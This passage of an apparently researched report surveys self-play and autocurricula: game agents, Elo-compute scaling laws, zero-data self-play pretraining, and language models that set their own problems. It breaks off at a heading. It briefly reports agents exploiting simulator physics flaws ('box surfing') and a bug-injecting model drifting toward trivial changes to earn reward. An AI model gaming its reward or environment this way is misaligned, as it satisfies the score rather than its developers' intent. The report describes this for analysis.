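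The baseline was the same number of agents trained with random settings and no copying, so both methods used similar compute. The method raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D tasks, from 147% to 181% on four Atari games, and from 36% to 39% on six small StarCraft II tasks. On English-to-German translation, it slightly beat settings that experts had tuned by hand. Copying the parameters and adapting the settings both contributed. A population of 20 to 40 was usually enough, and larger ones gave diminishing returns.

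These gains are useful, but they come from better tuning. The method does not create new challenges, and a developer scaling a single model can use it too. Involving many agents is not enough to make it evidence for autocurricula.

### What the compute bought

OpenAI reported that training OpenAI Five took 770 petaFLOP/s-days of compute, or about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. For AlphaZero and AlphaStar, DeepMind published chip counts and running times, which are enough to calculate only an upper bound. The upper bounds below assume that every TPU ran at maximum speed throughout, and real runs fall well short of that. The language-model figures are estimates based on each model's size and training data, using the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

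| System | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, chess copy | 2017 | Under 2 × 10^22 | Beat a champion chess program |
| AlphaZero, Go copy | 2017 | Under 6 × 10^22 | Beat a lightly trained AlphaGo Zero |
| BERT-Large (Google) | 2018 | About 3 × 10^20 | Classify text and find answers in it, after fine-tuning for each task |
| OpenAI Five | 2019 | About 7 × 10^22 | Beat the Dota 2 world champions, with 17 heroes |
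| OpenAI Five, retrained | 2019 | About 1.3 × 10^22 | Beat the original OpenAI Five in over 98% of games |
| AlphaStar, whole league | 2019 | Under 6 × 10^23 | Rank above 99.8% of StarCraft II players |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | About 3 × 10^23 | Translate, answer questions and write prose from a few examples |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 2022 | About 6 × 10^23 | The same kinds of task, more accurately |

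The ceilings leave out the ordinary processors that ran the games. AlphaStar needed the equivalent of about 150 28-core processors for each of its twelve learners. Pretraining a language model doesn't require running games to generate data, because the training text already exists.

Lack of compute does not explain why the game agents were narrow. OpenAI Five used over 200 times as much compute as BERT-Large. GPT-3 used about five times as much as OpenAI Five and could attempt almost any task that people can put into words. This is good evidence that breadth comes from human data. The comparison is a little unfair, though, because the teams behind the game agents were each trying only to win one game.

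### Skills outside the training game

*Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, credits AlphaZero as the first program to show that play can be both general and strong. The algorithm is general, but each game has its own network, so the network that learned chess cannot play shogi.

Even small changes to a game caused trouble. The publisher of StarCraft II replaced some of the official maps a few weeks before AlphaStar's test, and the team chose to play only on the four that remained instead of retraining. OpenAI trained OpenAI Five further after each new version of Dota 2. More generally, Jiang writes that RL agents easily overfit to the simulator they train in and stop learning once they master it.

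Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, tested transfer directly. Their agents played hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes, ramps and walls. Hiders earned a point for each moment that all of them were out of sight and lost one otherwise, and seekers got the reverse. Nothing in the reward mentioned the objects. The teams nevertheless went through six stages:

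1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters by moving boxes together and locking them in place.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to climb over the walls.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them before the seekers could move.
5. By 380 million games in total, seekers had learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" on the box to the shelter.
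6. Hiders responded by locking every box before building.

This is the clearest demonstration of an autocurriculum, since each strategy created the problem that the next one solved. The researchers had expected the sequence to end at the fourth stage, and they concede that the game probably has no seventh stage.

They then fine-tuned the agents on five new tasks with the same objects and controls, and compared them with agents trained from scratch and agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three tasks, which involved remembering a starting position, locking boxes in an unknown order and placing boxes on marked sites. They were slightly worse than the novelty-seeking agents at keeping count of hidden boxes. They also learned to build a shelter around an object a little more slowly than agents trained from scratch, even though hiders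 had built shelters millions of times. Baker and colleagues suspected that the agents' skills were too entangled with the original game to reuse, and expected more varied environments to help.

### XLand and the Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's XLand supplied that variety with a simulated 3D world in which a program generates the landscape, objects and rules of each game. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) defines a task as a world, a goal for each player, and the behaviour of the other players. Goals combine simple relations, such as "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow sphere", and the agent receives its goal as an input. Hide-and-seek needs only one relation per player, since the seeker's goal is to see the opponent and the hider's is not to be seen.

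The system trained a population of agents on tasks that it kept adjusting to their current ability. Each generation then helped teach the next and joined its pool of opponents. Training on a fixed set of tasks worked much less well. After 700,000 different games, the final agent could score some reward on every test level that a human could solve, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag that it had never played. With half an hour of extra training on a new task, it often improved greatly, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely.

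That is much broader transfer than hide-and-seek produced. But scoring some reward is a low bar, because an agent only has to meet its goal briefly. Stooke and colleagues describe the agent's behaviour as generally useful but not optimal for any particular task. For example, it would experiment with objects until something worked. The new games also had the same controls, physics, shapes and colours as the old ones.

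The Adaptive Agent (AdA) learned new tasks without changing its parameters. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) added hidden rules to XLand, such as one that turns a yellow sphere and a black cube into a purple cube when they touch. This gave more than 10^40 possible tasks. During training, the agent attempted the same task up to six times in a row, for 10 to 40 seconds each, and kept its memory between attempts. Training rewarded good experimentation, because an agent that used the first attempts to discover the rules scored better on the later ones. On new tasks written by people, AdA improved over a few minutes at a pace comparable to that of trained human players.

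AdA is probably the best evidence in this record that RL in simulated worlds can produce an ability to learn, which is more valuable than a fixed list of skills. But opponents seem to have played a fairly small part in its training. Some tasks involved other players, though most of the curriculum came from a filter. The system tried out each new task, compared AdA's score with that of an agent that did nothing, and trained on tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard. The Adaptive Agents Team also dropped the population-based training used for XLand. The step from hide-and-seek to AdA is therefore stronger evidence for training on varied, automatically selected tasks than for competition between agents.

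### What the simulators supplied

All these systems trained in worlds that could be simulated at large scale, with outcomes that a program could score. AlphaZero's search used the rules to determine the position after each move and who had won. AlphaStar ran 16,000 matches at once for each learner. Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could solve any contest between two opposing teams that a developer can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Most valuable work lacks these conditions. For example, a company can't repeat a merger millions of times, and people may disagree for years about whether it succeeded.

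Rewarding only wins was often not enough to train agents in the harder games. OpenAI Five added other rewards, and AlphaStar used human build orders. The hide-and-seek agents learned from one simple reward, but they needed hundreds of millions of games to reach the last stages of strategy.

The quality of the simulator also limited what the agents could learn. When Baker and colleagues varied the arena less from game to game, fewer of the six stages appeared. Their agents were also very good at finding flaws in the simulated physics. Box surfing works only because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on a box it is holding, so the skill would be useless to a real robot that had to move furniture.

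### Models that choose or generate the worlds

People built all of these worlds by hand, so good environments remained scarce. Recent work automates part of this process with language models and with world models, which are networks that predict what an agent will see after each action.

A language model can choose which task agents train on next. In *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026) gave a small video-language model recordings of a team of agents fighting StarCraft II battles and had it choose the battle they should practise next. After 16 such tasks, they fine-tuned the team on three battles it had never seen, which it won 84%, 76% and 53% of the time. Teams that had practised tasks in random order won 0%, 59% and 49% of the time. Teams whose tasks were chosen by numerical estimates of how much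 they could still learn almost never won.

These agents still needed ten million steps of practice on each new battle, because skills rarely transfer directly between battles in this game. Separate tuning for each battle also beat the video-based method on two of the three battles, but used about 100 times as many steps per battle. Other systems, such as OMNI-EPIC, have a language model write new environments as code. Pantè and colleagues note that this works only where a simulator lets a program define its worlds.

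A world model can replace the simulator for training. *Imagined Autocurricula* (Güzel, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) trained one for each of seven simple video games, using a million recorded steps from 200 levels per game. An agent practised only inside the world model, with a curriculum that favoured starting points where the agent did better than its own estimate. On new levels of the real games, it scored 17% to 48% higher than the best of several methods that learned directly from the recordings. It also beat an agent that practised in the same world model from random starting points, so the curriculum itself helped.

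The new levels belonged to the same seven games, so this is again transfer within a game. Güzel and colleagues hope to use much larger world models trained on internet video, though in 2025 nobody had shown that such models were useful for training general agents. Such a model could supply the rich simulator but not, by itself, a win condition. In their experiments, a second network learned to predict rewards by training on recordings of games that already had scoring.

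## Whether returns to self-play follow a predictable curve

The results in games show how far self-play got with the compute that DeepMind and OpenAI gave it, but a forecaster also needs to know how much further it would have got with ten times as much. In several board games, an agent's rating rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute, until the agent nears perfect play. In 2026 researchers fitted a similar curve to models that trained only on self-generated data and then had to predict real text, images and sound. The newer result matters more for forecasts of general AI, but it comes from very small models.

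### Ratings and compute in board games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained AlphaZero agents to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. On each board size, the best Elo rating for a given amount of training compute stayed near random play at first, then rose steadily and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, each tenfold increase in compute added about 500 Elo points, regardless of board size.

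Perfect play took about seven times as much compute for each step up in board size. By that rule, a 9 × 9 board needs 7^6, or roughly 118,000, times as much compute as a 3 × 3 board. Because the pattern was so regular, Jones could predict results on large boards from experiments on small ones.

Jones also measured how far extra training can replace search during play. At a fixed playing strength, ten times the training compute cut the inference compute needed per move to about a fifteenth. Extra training can't reduce it further once the program looks at only one position per move, because no search is left to remove. A developer who expects to play millions of games should therefore put more compute into training, and less into search, than one who needs to win a single match.

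Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that ratings in Jones's data level off as more inference compute is spent on search. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) fitted the same data with a curve whose slope can change, and the curve extrapolated accurately, so this relationship was predictable too.

### Why the rating rises with the logarithm of compute

The straight line in Jones's results has a simple mathematical meaning, which Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, spelled out. Give each player i a strength g_i, and suppose that the chance of i beating j is

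P = g_i / (g_i + g_j)

One can think of g as a number of lottery tickets, with one draw deciding the game. A player with three tickets beats a player with one ticket three times out of four. Elo is the same strength on a logarithmic scale:

Elo = 400 log10 g

Now suppose that strength is a power law in training compute, g = kC^a, where k and a are constants. Substituting gives

Elo = 400 log10 k + 400a log10 C

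The first term is the same for every agent, so it cancels out when one agent's rating is subtracted from another's. The second adds 400a points for each tenfold increase in compute. If Elo rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, then strength follows a power law in compute.

For the game Connect Four, Neumann and Gros measured an exponent of a = 0.55. An agent with ten times its opponent's compute is therefore 10^0.55, or 3.55, times as strong. It leads by 220 Elo points and should score 3.55/4.55, or 78%. With a hundred times the compute, it is 12.6 times as strong, leads by 440 points and should score 93%. Each tenfold increase in compute adds 220 points to the lead, but the score can't rise much above 93%.

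Jones's rule of thumb for the Hex results is that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. Jones explained this with a toy model in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute and the highest number wins. In that model a is exactly 1, so a tenfold increase in compute adds 400 Elo points. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), an analysis of language-model agents, uses the same slope as a baseline because an agent gains at that rate by making more independent attempts. The measured slope for Hex was a little steeper and implies a win rate of about 71% with twice the compute.

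| Game | Exponent a | Elo points per tenfold compute | Expected score against an agent with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | About 1.3 | About 500 | 95% |
| Toy model of random draws | 1 | 400 | 91% |
| Connect Four | 0.55 | 220 | 78% |
| Pentago | 0.55 | 220 | 78% |
| Oware | 0.37 | 148 | 70% |

The exponents differ by more than a factor of three, so a forecaster can't apply one game's slope to another. Neumann and Gros did not know why Hex was so much steeper, but they suggested the game itself or the design of the networks as possible reasons.

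Their evidence for the straight line is good. They trained each configuration six times and compared 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago, a game in which players line up five marbles on a board with rotating quarters. Using programs that can solve the games, they found that the trend broke only when agents came close to perfect play. They also recalculated the Connect Four ratings using only games against the solver, in case their agents all had the same blind spots, and found almost the same relationship between network size and strength.

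The formula assumes that one number can describe a player's strength. This is reasonable for Connect Four but less safe for games such as rock-paper-scissors or StarCraft II, where strategy A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

Neumann and Gros also worked out how large a network should be for a given amount of compute. In Connect Four, strength grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.88 when compute was plentiful. Dividing the compute exponent, 0.55, by 0.88 shows that the best network size grows as compute to the power of about 0.62. That is somewhat faster than in the language-model law, where size and data grow about equally. If the same relationship holds for Go and chess, DeepMind could have trained a stronger AlphaZero with the same compute by making its network up to a hundred times larger. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this because those games are far more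 complex and AlphaZero used a different type of network.

### Where the laws come from and where they fail

Two years later, the same researchers looked for the cause. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each board position came up in their agents' games. The frequencies followed Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word frequencies, in which the nth most common item appears with a frequency proportional to 1/n^α. In Connect Four and Pentago, α was between about 0.8 and 1. If α is 1, the hundredth most common position appears a hundredth as often as the most common.

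This is largely because the game branches. Every game begins from the same position, a few positions are possible after one move, and the number multiplies with each further move. Neumann and Gros found a similar pattern when the moves were random, so the pattern doesn't depend on good play.

A theory of language models suggests how Zipf's law could produce a scaling law. It assumes that a network learns the most common tasks first and that each task takes up a fixed number of parameters. A larger network learns more tasks, but each additional task comes up less often, so the improvement shrinks in a regular way. The AlphaZero agents partly fit this description. They predicted the outcome of common positions best, even though those positions are the hardest for a conventional solver because so much of the game remains.

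Neumann and Gros tested the link by varying the randomness in how trained Connect Four agents chose moves. This changed both how steeply the position frequencies fell and the exponent relating strength to network size. The agents' move quality stayed the same over the range they tested, so weaker play can't explain the result. However, the relationship deviated from the straight line the theory predicts, and they say a full account of scaling in RL is still missing.

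The law failed in checkers and Oware, a game of capturing seeds. Agents got stronger as their networks grew, but only up to a certain size, and then got weaker. Oware agents trained with other settings reached higher ratings, so the agents had not reached perfect play.

Both games end with few pieces on the board, so thousands of different matches finish in the same small set of positions. Those endings are therefore among the most common positions in training. The large Oware networks became better at these endings but lost what they had learned about openings. Knowledge of openings is more useful, because a short search can solve most endings but not an opening. Neumann and Gros suggest that the value of an opening keeps changing as the players improve, while the value of an ending stays fixed and is therefore easier to retain.

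In 2022 they had attributed the Oware failure to how the program represented the board. Their later explanation is better supported, at least for Oware, but it came after the failure, so a forecaster who had fitted a line to the smaller networks would have had no warning of it.

### How well the curve extrapolates

A curve that fits existing results may not predict the next one. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test, though it applies the same kind of curve to single agents rather than self-play. The Google DeepMind team trained agents on Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a game of survival and exploration. The agents had no opponents, so the team calculated Elo ratings by running every agent on the same 1,024 levels and counting the higher scorer on each level as the winner.

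The line for each game was fitted to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, with a slope of 241 points per tenfold increase in compute for Starpilot and 224 for Craftax. At ten times the largest fitted run, the forecasts were off by about 41 and 45 points, respectively. At a hundred times, they were about 80 points too high in both games. An 80-point error means the agents did about as well as the line predicts for a little less than half the compute they used, which is accurate enough for planning a budget. Forecasts based on the ordinary game score were considerably worse, because designers may award points in a way that doesn't reflect steady learning.

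Both long-range forecasts missed in the same direction. This could be chance or an early sign that returns were slowing, and two games are too few to tell which.

### Self-play without human data

Board games provide little evidence about whether self-play could replace pretraining, since the agents learn nothing outside the game. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) tested a much more general form of self-play in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They trained a pair of small language models from random starting parameters, without any natural text, images or sound, and measured how well one of them predicted unseen real data.

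The first model, the generator, writes short computer programs that run on a universal Turing machine, a simple machine that can in principle run any program. Each program prints a sequence of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the second model, the learner, tries to predict each next byte. For example, a program might print the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, and every possible string of them runs without an error.

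Each round has three steps:

1. The generator writes a batch of programs. The system adds altered copies of earlier successes and some old programs, so that the models don't forget them.
2. The machine runs the programs and records what they print.
3. The learner trains on the output by ordinary next-byte prediction. RL then makes the generator more likely to write the kinds of program that earned a high reward.

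The hard part is choosing the reward. Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding programs that the learner found difficult to predict. But a program can be difficult simply because it prints random bytes, which teach the learner nothing. They instead reward programs that push the learner further in a direction in which it has already been learning:

r = |⟨∇L(y; θ_now), P(θ_past − θ_now)⟩|

Here y is the program's output and L is the learner's prediction error on it. The gradient ∇L shows how a small change in each parameter would affect that error. θ_now is the learner's current parameters, and θ_past is its parameters from halfway through training so far. P scales each parameter by the size of the steps the training algorithm is taking, and the angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results.

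A simplified example ignores P and gives the learner only two parameters. Since the halfway point, the first parameter has risen by 2 and the second has not changed. Training on one program's output would raise them by 0.5 and 0.1, so its reward is 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.1 = 1. Random bytes would change them by 0 and 0.9, for a reward of 0. A program that the learner has almost mastered would change them by 0.01 and 0, for a reward of 0.02. The generator therefore gets the most reward from patterns that extend what the learner has recently learned.

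The generator produced Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences within 512 rounds. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these in 164 million randomly written programs, the equivalent of more than 53,000 rounds. They also trained new learners on programs from different stages of the generator's training. Learners trained on programs from later stages better predicted real text, audio and images, so the generator was progressing rather than cycling through the same kinds of programs.

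The learner also picked up some general skills. It could reverse a string, look up a value in a list of pairs and add two numbers without further training, given enough examples in its input.

### The fitted law and its baselines

For each kind of real data, Cowsik and colleagues took the best result at each level of compute and fitted

L(C) = E + AC^−a

L is the error in bits per byte, so lower is better. A model that assigns equal probability to all 256 possible bytes scores 8. As in the language-model law, E is the floor, and a sets how quickly the error approaches it. On web text, a was 0.123, so each tenfold increase in compute removed about a quarter of the error above the floor.

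They compared self-play with two kinds of artificial data that don't adapt to the learner. The first was random programs in the same language. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) had already shown that a model trained on the output of random computations can make useful predictions about real data. The new result is that the model improves much faster when self-play chooses the programs.

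It is less clear how much of this comes from the reward. In tests with one-million-parameter models, random programs led to an error of 7.75 on web text, while self-play led to 5.34. When the researchers shuffled the rewards, so that programs received each other's scores, the error was 5.96. The reward no longer identified the useful programs, yet about three-quarters of the gain on text remained, compared with about a third of the gain on images. Other parts of the system, such as training a generator at all or reusing old programs, may therefore explain much of the advantage on text.

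The second baseline was a set of random grammars, which produce nested, repetitive strings somewhat like sentences. People designed this simple source of data with language in mind, and it beat self-play, an elaborate search through all possible programs, on text and code. Self-play was much better on images, music and speech. It is the more general method, but its worse results on text and code are a serious weakness for anyone forecasting language models.

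### Similar slopes, different floors

The most striking claim in the paper is that error falls with self-play compute about as fast as it does when models train on real data. Cowsik and colleagues set their exponents beside published ones:

| Test data | Exponent from self-play | Published exponents from training on real data |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048 to 0.099 |
| Small photographs | 0.066 or 0.145, depending on encoding | 0.065 to 0.10 |
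| Audio | 0.141 or 0.260, depending on encoding | 0.12 to 0.14 |
| C code | 0.116 | 0.17 |
| Formal mathematics | 0.129 | 0.17 |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01 to 0.06 |

Apart from DNA, the numbers are similar, but this is weak evidence that the two kinds of training work equally well. Storing the same photographs in a different order more than doubled the exponent, and the published figures come from other models and data formats. The fit also estimates the exponent and the floor together, so if the fitted floor is too high, the remaining error seems to disappear faster than it does.

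Even models with identical exponents could differ greatly in ability. Suppose two models both have an exponent of 0.12 and an error 1 bit above their floor, but one has a floor of 1 bit and the other a floor of 4. Ten times the compute lowers the first model's error from 2 bits to 1.76 and the second's from 5 to 4.76. The second model remains a poor predictor however much compute it gets, because its error can't fall below 4 bits.

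A similar difference probably separates self-play from pretraining. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 nats per token is about 0.7 bits per byte, assuming four bytes per token. The one-million-parameter self-play model scored 5.34 bits per byte. The comparison is unfair because Chinchilla is 70,000 times larger, but size is not the only reason for the gap.

Cowsik and colleagues explain the rest by splitting what a model learns into two parts. Universal structure includes patterns such as repetition, nesting and copying, which occur in many kinds of data. Contingent information is specific to our world, such as the spelling of "Wednesday" or the capital of Peru. They extend the language-model scaling law to give each its own term:

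L = E + A/N^α + B/D_c^β + C/D_u^γ

N is the number of parameters, D_c is the amount of contingent information available to the model, and D_u is the amount of universal structure. (C is a constant here, not compute.) Self-play can increase D_u but not D_c, because running abstract programs cannot reveal contingent facts such as the capital of Peru. The third term therefore stays fixed and raises the floor on the error. If self-play produces universal structure at a power-law rate, the error above that floor also falls as a power law.

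Real data supplies both kinds of information, and in the long run the term that shrinks more slowly determines the slope. Cowsik and colleagues cautiously infer from the similar exponents that universal structure may explain much of what models gain from more real data. The split is persuasive, but that inference is much less so, because the formula has enough adjustable constants to fit many results and the exponents it has to explain vary with the encoding.

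The DNA result is a further reason for doubt, because some of its unusually steep improvement may come from easy gains. The file uses only eight of the 256 possible byte values, so a model can go from 8 bits per byte to 3 by learning which values occur, without learning any biology.

Cowsik and colleagues trained their models without natural data, as the "zero data" in the title indicates, but they used the models' error on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They acknowledge this as a limited leak. The text and DNA curves are therefore less independent than the others, and a developer with no real data would have had no obvious way to choose those settings.

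Scale is the largest uncertainty. Every model had fewer than 25 million parameters. At six operations per parameter per token, training the largest learner took about 5 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly 1/600,000 of the compute used to pretrain Kimi K2. Zheng and colleagues' forecasts were already noticeably too high at a hundred times the compute of the runs used to fit them.

A more practical use is to run self-play first and then train on real data. Cowsik and colleagues tried this with a 24.4-million-parameter model. It needed 320 million tokens of audio instead of 496 million, and 421 million tokens of images instead of 588 million. By the end of training, the advantage in accuracy had narrowed considerably. Self-play saved about 340 million tokens of real data in total, but its own budget was 34 billion tokens. The method would be worthwhile only if a developer could reuse one self-play model many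 times, as the researchers suggest, or if real data were so scarce that saving it justified the compute.

### Which skills appear, and when

All these curves track an average. A rating combines everything an agent does in a game, and a loss combines every byte it predicts, so neither shows which abilities produced an improvement. Cowsik and colleagues' learner could add two numbers by the end of training, but no one could have predicted when it would learn to do so from the falling error on web text. Researchers have also fitted curves to the share of theorems that self-play systems can prove, which comes closer to measuring a useful skill but is still an average over many problems.

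Average prediction error can also be a poor guide to average playing strength. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four agents on positions labelled by a perfect solver. As the networks grew, their error in predicting the winner fell and then rose, while the agents' playing strength kept increasing, so tracking the error would have missed most of the progress.

The choice of measure also affects the long-range forecast. Fogelson and colleagues note that strength in a game without draws can in principle grow without limit, while the win rate against any fixed opponent can't exceed 100%. Chess programs keep gaining Elo points, but a cheap smartphone can already beat the world champion. Further gains don't matter to someone who only wants to know when a machine will beat every human, though they could decide every match between two companies' competing programs.

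A smooth curve can hide changes in which skills agents are learning, as it did with the Craftax agents that Zheng and colleagues trained. Up to about 10^14 FLOP, the agents improved mainly by getting better at fighting. With three times as much compute, they learned to enter a dungeon, which is harder to reach but more rewarding, and they stopped fighting because the first level doesn't require it. For a while a smaller network outperformed a larger one, probably because the agents were replacing one skill with another and didn't need the extra capacity. A forecaster who extrapolated from the earlier fighting results would have wrongly predicted that the agents would keep getting better at fighting.

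## Language models that set their own problems

Most self-play with language models starts from a pretrained model that can already do a good deal of maths and programming. Self-play replaces the human-written tasks in the model's reinforcement learning stage. In several comparisons, models trained this way did better than models trained on human-written tasks. However, their progress usually stops after a few rounds and often reverses.

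### One model in two roles

The usual method is asymmetric self-play, in which a proposer writes problems, a solver attempts each one several times, and a checker marks the attempts. The proposer and solver are often the same model with different instructions, so training it on one job also changes how it does the other.

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) built problems from short Python programs. Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. For example, the model might propose a program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, with the list 3, 1, 4 as input. A Python interpreter runs the program and returns 16. The solver then has to work out one part from the others. It may have to predict the 16, find a list that produces 16, or write the program.

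The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward, r, depends on the share of attempts that succeed, s:

r = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1

r = 0 if s is exactly 0 or exactly 1

The proposer earns 0.75 if the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts, and 0.25 if it succeeds in six. The proposer earns nothing for impossible or trivial problems, because the solver learns nothing when its attempts all fail or all succeed. The proposer also can't earn a reward by attaching a wrong answer to an easy problem, because the interpreter computes the answer.

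Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points from this training. Models trained this way beat earlier models that had used RL on human-curated problems by an average of 1.8 points across maths and code. Training this way on Python problems alone also raised the maths scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while models trained by RL on expert-written code tasks gained an average of 0.65 points in maths.

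"Zero data" describes only the RL stage, because the models had already learned from human text and code in pretraining. That earlier learning affected the results. In maths, the coding version of one model scored 3.6 points below the general version before RL and 0.7 points above it afterwards.

### Votes and opponents as checkers

R-Zero, another method from 2025, does not use the interpreter. According to *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026), a Challenger writes maths questions in ordinary language, and a Solver answers each one several times. R-Zero treats the most common answer as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half the answers match it, because this suggests the question is at the edge of the Solver's ability. Voting works for any question with a short answer, but if the Solver makes the same mistake most of the time, the training reinforces that mistake.

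In *SPIRAL* (2025), the model plays against itself in zero-sum language games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The opponent, rather than a problem-setter, provides the difficulty, and the rules determine who won. Of the language-model methods described here, this is the closest to AlphaZero.

Li and colleagues compared all three on Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. Before this further training, the model averaged 42.6 on seven maths benchmarks. Absolute Zero raised the average to 46.4, SPIRAL to 47.0 and R-Zero to 49.1. SPIRAL's result is the most relevant to transfer, because the model practised games and improved at maths. The agents trained on hide-and-seek transferred far less of what they learned, even to tasks in the same simulated arena. A likely reason is that the language model had already learned maths from human text, so practising games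 only had to improve how it used that knowledge.

Gains over an untrained model can mislead, though. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, Li and colleagues report a score of 37.4 for untrained Qwen3-4B-Base, while *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.7 for the same model. R-Zero's gain over the untrained model is 14 points in the first paper and less than 4 in the second. Differences in how the teams ran the test probably explain most of this gap, since a model that has only been pretrained can lose marks for not answering in the expected format. Comparing against a model trained with ordinary RL is more informative, because both models have learned to answer in that format.

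### Practice in real software and invented worlds

The best-controlled comparison of this kind comes from Meta. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, had one model both create and repair bugs in real software projects:

1. The bug-injection agent explores a project, works out how to run its tests, and breaks the code. It also removes or weakens some of the tests that would reveal the bug.
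2. A series of automatic checks confirms that the bug is real. For example, tests that passed before must now fail, and each changed file must contribute to the failure.
3. The solver receives the broken project and the missing tests, and tries to make every test pass.
4. If it fails, its flawed repair can become a new bug for another attempt.

The injector's reward is −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid bug that the solver always or never fixes. Otherwise, the reward is 1 − 1.8s, where s is the fraction of attempts in which the solver fixes the bug. A bug that the solver fixes a quarter of the time therefore scores 0.55, and one that it fixes three-quarters of the time scores −0.35. With simple instructions, the injector drifted towards trivial one-line changes. The results improved when the researchers told it to delete substantial pieces of code or undo past changes to the project.

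The self-play model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. It stayed ahead of a control model on both benchmarks throughout training. The control started from the same model and used the same projects and settings, but learned from issue descriptions and tests that people had written or curated. The benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, and the self-play model had never seen such descriptions in its RL training.

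People still wrote the projects, and Wei and colleagues consider this essential. They point out that someone with only a Python interpreter could learn all of Python and still know little about what real codebases contain.

In August, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SPADE*, went further and had the model write entire training environments. An Environment Designer writes a small world as a program, including its rules and scoring, and a Reasoning Agent acts in it over one or more turns. The worlds include logic games and simulated office software. The designer also writes a hint for each one, and its reward depends partly on how much the hint helps:

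regret = average score with the hint − average score without it

If the agent scores 0.2 without the hint and 0.7 with it, the regret is 0.5. As in Jiang's maze curriculum, impossible worlds and worlds the agent has mastered both give a regret of about zero. SPADE gives regret a weight of 40%, and the other 60% rewards worlds the agent wins about half the time.

SPADE raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's average score across eight benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. RL on 400 hand-engineered environments reached 53.0. Most of SPADE's gain came from reasoning puzzles, and its scores on two maths competitions rose by only about one point. When the designer wrote simulated software tools instead of games, the model gained 13.9 points on the benchmark most similar to the generated tasks and 3.6 on the least similar.

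Each method trained for 400 iterations, but the methods didn't use equal compute. In the games experiments, the attempts with hints increased the number of attempts at each environment by a quarter, and writing the environments took additional compute. SPADE's lead over the hand-built environments would probably shrink if the baseline had the same total compute.

| Method | Starting model | What checks the answers | Gain over the starting model | Gain over RL on human-made tasks |
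|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Python interpreter | 3.8 points in maths | 1.8 points over earlier models, in tests with other Qwen models |
| SPIRAL | Qwen3-4B-Base | Rules of the game | 4.4 points in maths | Not compared by Li and colleagues |
| R-Zero | Qwen3-4B-Base | Majority vote | 6.5 points in maths | Not compared by Li and colleagues |
| Self-play SWE-RL | Code World Model before RL | Software tests | 10.4 and 7.8 points on two software benchmarks | Ahead throughout training |
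| SPADE | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | Code written by the designer | 8.1 points over eight benchmarks | 5.3 points |

The evidence conflicts on whether larger models gain more, which is what a forecaster would most like to know. Absolute Zero's gains grew with model size. SPADE's lead over the hand-built environments was 1.6 points at 4 billion parameters, 1.7 at 8 billion and 5.3 at 30 billion. But the 30-billion model uses only about 3 billion parameters on any one token, and part of the wider lead arose because the hand-built environments made that model worse at maths. Li and colleagues found that the smaller model gained more. R-Zero gained 6.5 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and 5.5 on the 8-billion one, and their own method gained 10.0 and 7.3. Stronger models may have less left to gain on these tests. All of these models are far smaller than Kimi K2.

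### Self-Guided Self-Play

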